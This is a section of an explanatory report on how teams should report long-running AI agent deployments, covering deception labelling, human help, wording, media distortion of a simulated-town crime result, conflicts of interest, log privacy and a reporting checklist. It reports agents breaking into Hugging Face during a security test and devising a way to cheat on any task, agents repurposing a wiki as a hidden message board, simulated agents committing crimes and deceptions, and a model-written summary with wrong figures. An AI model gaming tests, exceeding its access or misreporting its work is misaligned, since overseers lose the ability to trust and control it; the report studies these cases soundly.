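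Automatic labels need the same checking. A language model flagged 28 possible deceptions in the mixed town and 16 in the Gemini town, but the records confirmed only 12 and 5 of them, respectively. Some of the rejected flags were on agents' true reports of thefts and fires.

A team should also check what its agents write about their own work. On the twelfth day in the mixed town, an agent called Lovely published a statistical analysis of 2,110 tool calls. Akkil and colleagues describe the analysis as an example of what agents do over long periods and keep its numbers out of their own results. AI Digest was less careful and published a model-written summary that gave the wrong order counts for its merchandise contest.

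Reports can easily leave out human help. Pilditch and colleagues analyse an example run in which an agent attempted a machine-learning study. The run included 57 messages from a human operator and 554 tool calls by the main agent. The operator was there to solve practical problems, not to direct the research, but readers would need to see the messages to confirm that. Shapira and colleagues rate their agents at level 2 on a published autonomy scale from 0 to 5, meaning that the agents can carry out defined tasks but don't reliably recognise when to hand control back to a person. Readers learn more from such a rating than from the word "autonomous" alone.

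Words such as "believed" and "wanted" are hard to avoid when describing agents. Shapira and colleagues say they use them only for observable behaviour and agents' reports about themselves, and reserve "responsibility" for people and institutions. This is a sensible compromise. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects more strongly to "rogue", calling it an anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but hides important issues.

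The wording does most harm when it includes a motive that nobody has checked. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security test. Ajeya Cotra helped investigate the attack for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI. Techdirt reports that she had assumed the agents wanted to steal the answers to their tasks. The investigators found that the agents had instead worked out a method of cheating that could produce the answer to any task in the test. A report written before anyone read the logs could have described the break-in correctly but given the wrong motive for it.

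### From 183 crimes to a headline

The Grok town in Emergence World shows how a result can change by the time it reaches the public. In the company's post, Akkil and colleagues reported that agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast committed 183 crimes in about four days, before their world ended. They also gave the other towns' results, said the figures came from one representative run, and made no causal claims about the models.

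Fortune (2026) repeated the number but described each simulation as "governed by a different AI". The agents were only residents, so no model governed a town. Fortune also replaced GPT-5-mini with ChatGPT, the name of a product that many readers use. Gizmodo added the useful comparison that Gemini's total was higher but covered 15 days. But it also described the model as being in charge, writing of "96 hours of oversight".

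IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* presented Grok as the cause, though the rest of the headline mentions a simulation. On 1 June, the OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026) added the story to a database of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-generated summary claims that Claude and Gemini "maintained order", although the Gemini town had 683 crimes, the most of any town. The database warns readers not to take its entries as the OECD's official views.

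By then several facts that would have changed a reader's impression had gone:

- The figures came from one of several runs, on a version of Grok that the researchers chose partly for its low cost.
- All ten GPT-5-mini agents also died, within seven days and with only two crimes.
- Agents die when they run out of energy or lose a vote, so a high crime count doesn't by itself explain the deaths.
- In the mixed town, agents on the same Grok model broke rules in 0.4% of their actions, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town.

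The last of these is the most damaging to the headline, because it suggests that the model's behaviour depended heavily on its surroundings.

The company made some of this distortion easy. A table in its paper lists the Grok town's violence as "Extreme" and its key trait as "Collapse." In September, Live Science reported that, according to the researchers, the models were inclined to commit crimes because they had ample time to develop personalities, though the first punch in the Grok town came on the first day. The headline "All ten Grok agents die within four days in one simulated town" would have been accurate and about as short as the published one. Printing "one representative run per town" on the crime chart itself might also have helped, since journalists often copy a chart without the text around it.

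### Who gains from the results

Most of the teams behind these deployments stand to gain from certain results. Anthropic sells the model that ran the shop, and Index built the matching system whose introductions it counted. But teams can also benefit when their agents fail. Trouble at Andon Market brings Andon Labs publicity, and researchers who set out to break agents have a better paper if they succeed. Emergence AI's alarming results support the case for the kind of safety system it promotes. A reader should therefore ask which result would have disappointed the team, and whether the team could have left it out unnoticed.

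Alzahrani discloses that he is associated with Aqrab.ai, a project whose files appear in his inventory of work. Helwig points out that both the human and the agent reporting on his memory system had helped build it. These disclosures help readers see where to be careful, but they don't correct the figures.

An outside investigator is a stronger safeguard. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Techdirt. But its investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training or how OpenAI ran its own inquiry. An outside report should state who set its scope and whether the company could remove anything before publication.

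Teams also control when a result comes out. Techdirt reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did that its agents had taken over an old German-language wiki as a message board. If a team announces a publication date before a deployment starts, outsiders can see when the results are late, as they could when Edge City's promised September dataset did not appear.

### Open logs and participants' privacy

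The logs that would settle most of these questions also contain a lot of other people's writing. Alzahrani withholds raw conversations, passwords and collaborators' unpublished work, and notes that even his system's backup may contain private material. Most of the researchers who attacked Ash also co-wrote the paper, so they could decide to publish their own messages. A shop's employees are less free to refuse publication, since refusing might displease their employer.

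Removing names often isn't enough to keep people anonymous, particularly with a staff as small as Andon Market's. Agents also copy what people tell them into memory files and messages to other agents, so a detail deleted from one conversation may remain elsewhere.

A team can publish a ledger of events instead of the conversations. Each line would give the day, the kind of event, who started it, what the agent did and whether staff stepped in, but none of the conversation's text. For example, a line might record that on 12 June a customer asked for a discount, the agent agreed and no staff stepped in. Alzahrani says he is preparing a de-identified ledger.

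A reader could recalculate every rate from such a ledger but couldn't tell whether the team had classified the events correctly. An outsider who has signed a confidentiality agreement could check the classifications against a random sample of the full logs and publish the number of disagreements. Software that links each label to the transcript would make this quicker. The team needs to ask participants during setup for permission to let an outsider read the logs, because they may be impossible to reach after they go home.

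### A reporting list

A team should be able to complete this list in two or three pages. The last column separates published practice from this report's proposals.

| Item | What to report | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Versions and dates | Exact models, scaffold and instructions, with start and end dates | Published: Shapira and colleagues for models and scaffold. Proposed: the full instructions |
| Agent-hours | Number of agents, active hours and the rule for counting them | Published: Alzahrani's rule for active time. Proposed: multiplying by the number of agents |
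| Interventions | Number, dates and exact wording | Published: the count in Pilditch and colleagues. Proposed: the wording of each |
| Upgrades | Date, reason and anything else that changed that week | Published: dates and reasons in the MalleableSpace study. Proposed: the other changes |
| Failures | Number, definition and how many chances there were to fail | Published: Helwig |
| Excluded data | What the team left out, how much and why | Published: Helwig's five test reminders |
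| Consent | Who agreed to what, and how many outsiders the agents contacted | Published: consent to share material in the MalleableSpace study. Proposed: the count of outsiders |
| Costs | Model fees, other spending and hours of staff time | Published: Alzahrani's spending. Proposed: staff time |
| Funding and interests | Who paid, who benefits and who could change the text | Published: Alzahrani's disclosure of interests. Proposed: control over the text |
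| State at shutdown | Open obligations, active credentials, and data kept or deleted | Proposed |

Where a team has no figure for an item, it should write "not recorded", because readers may take a blank space for a zero.
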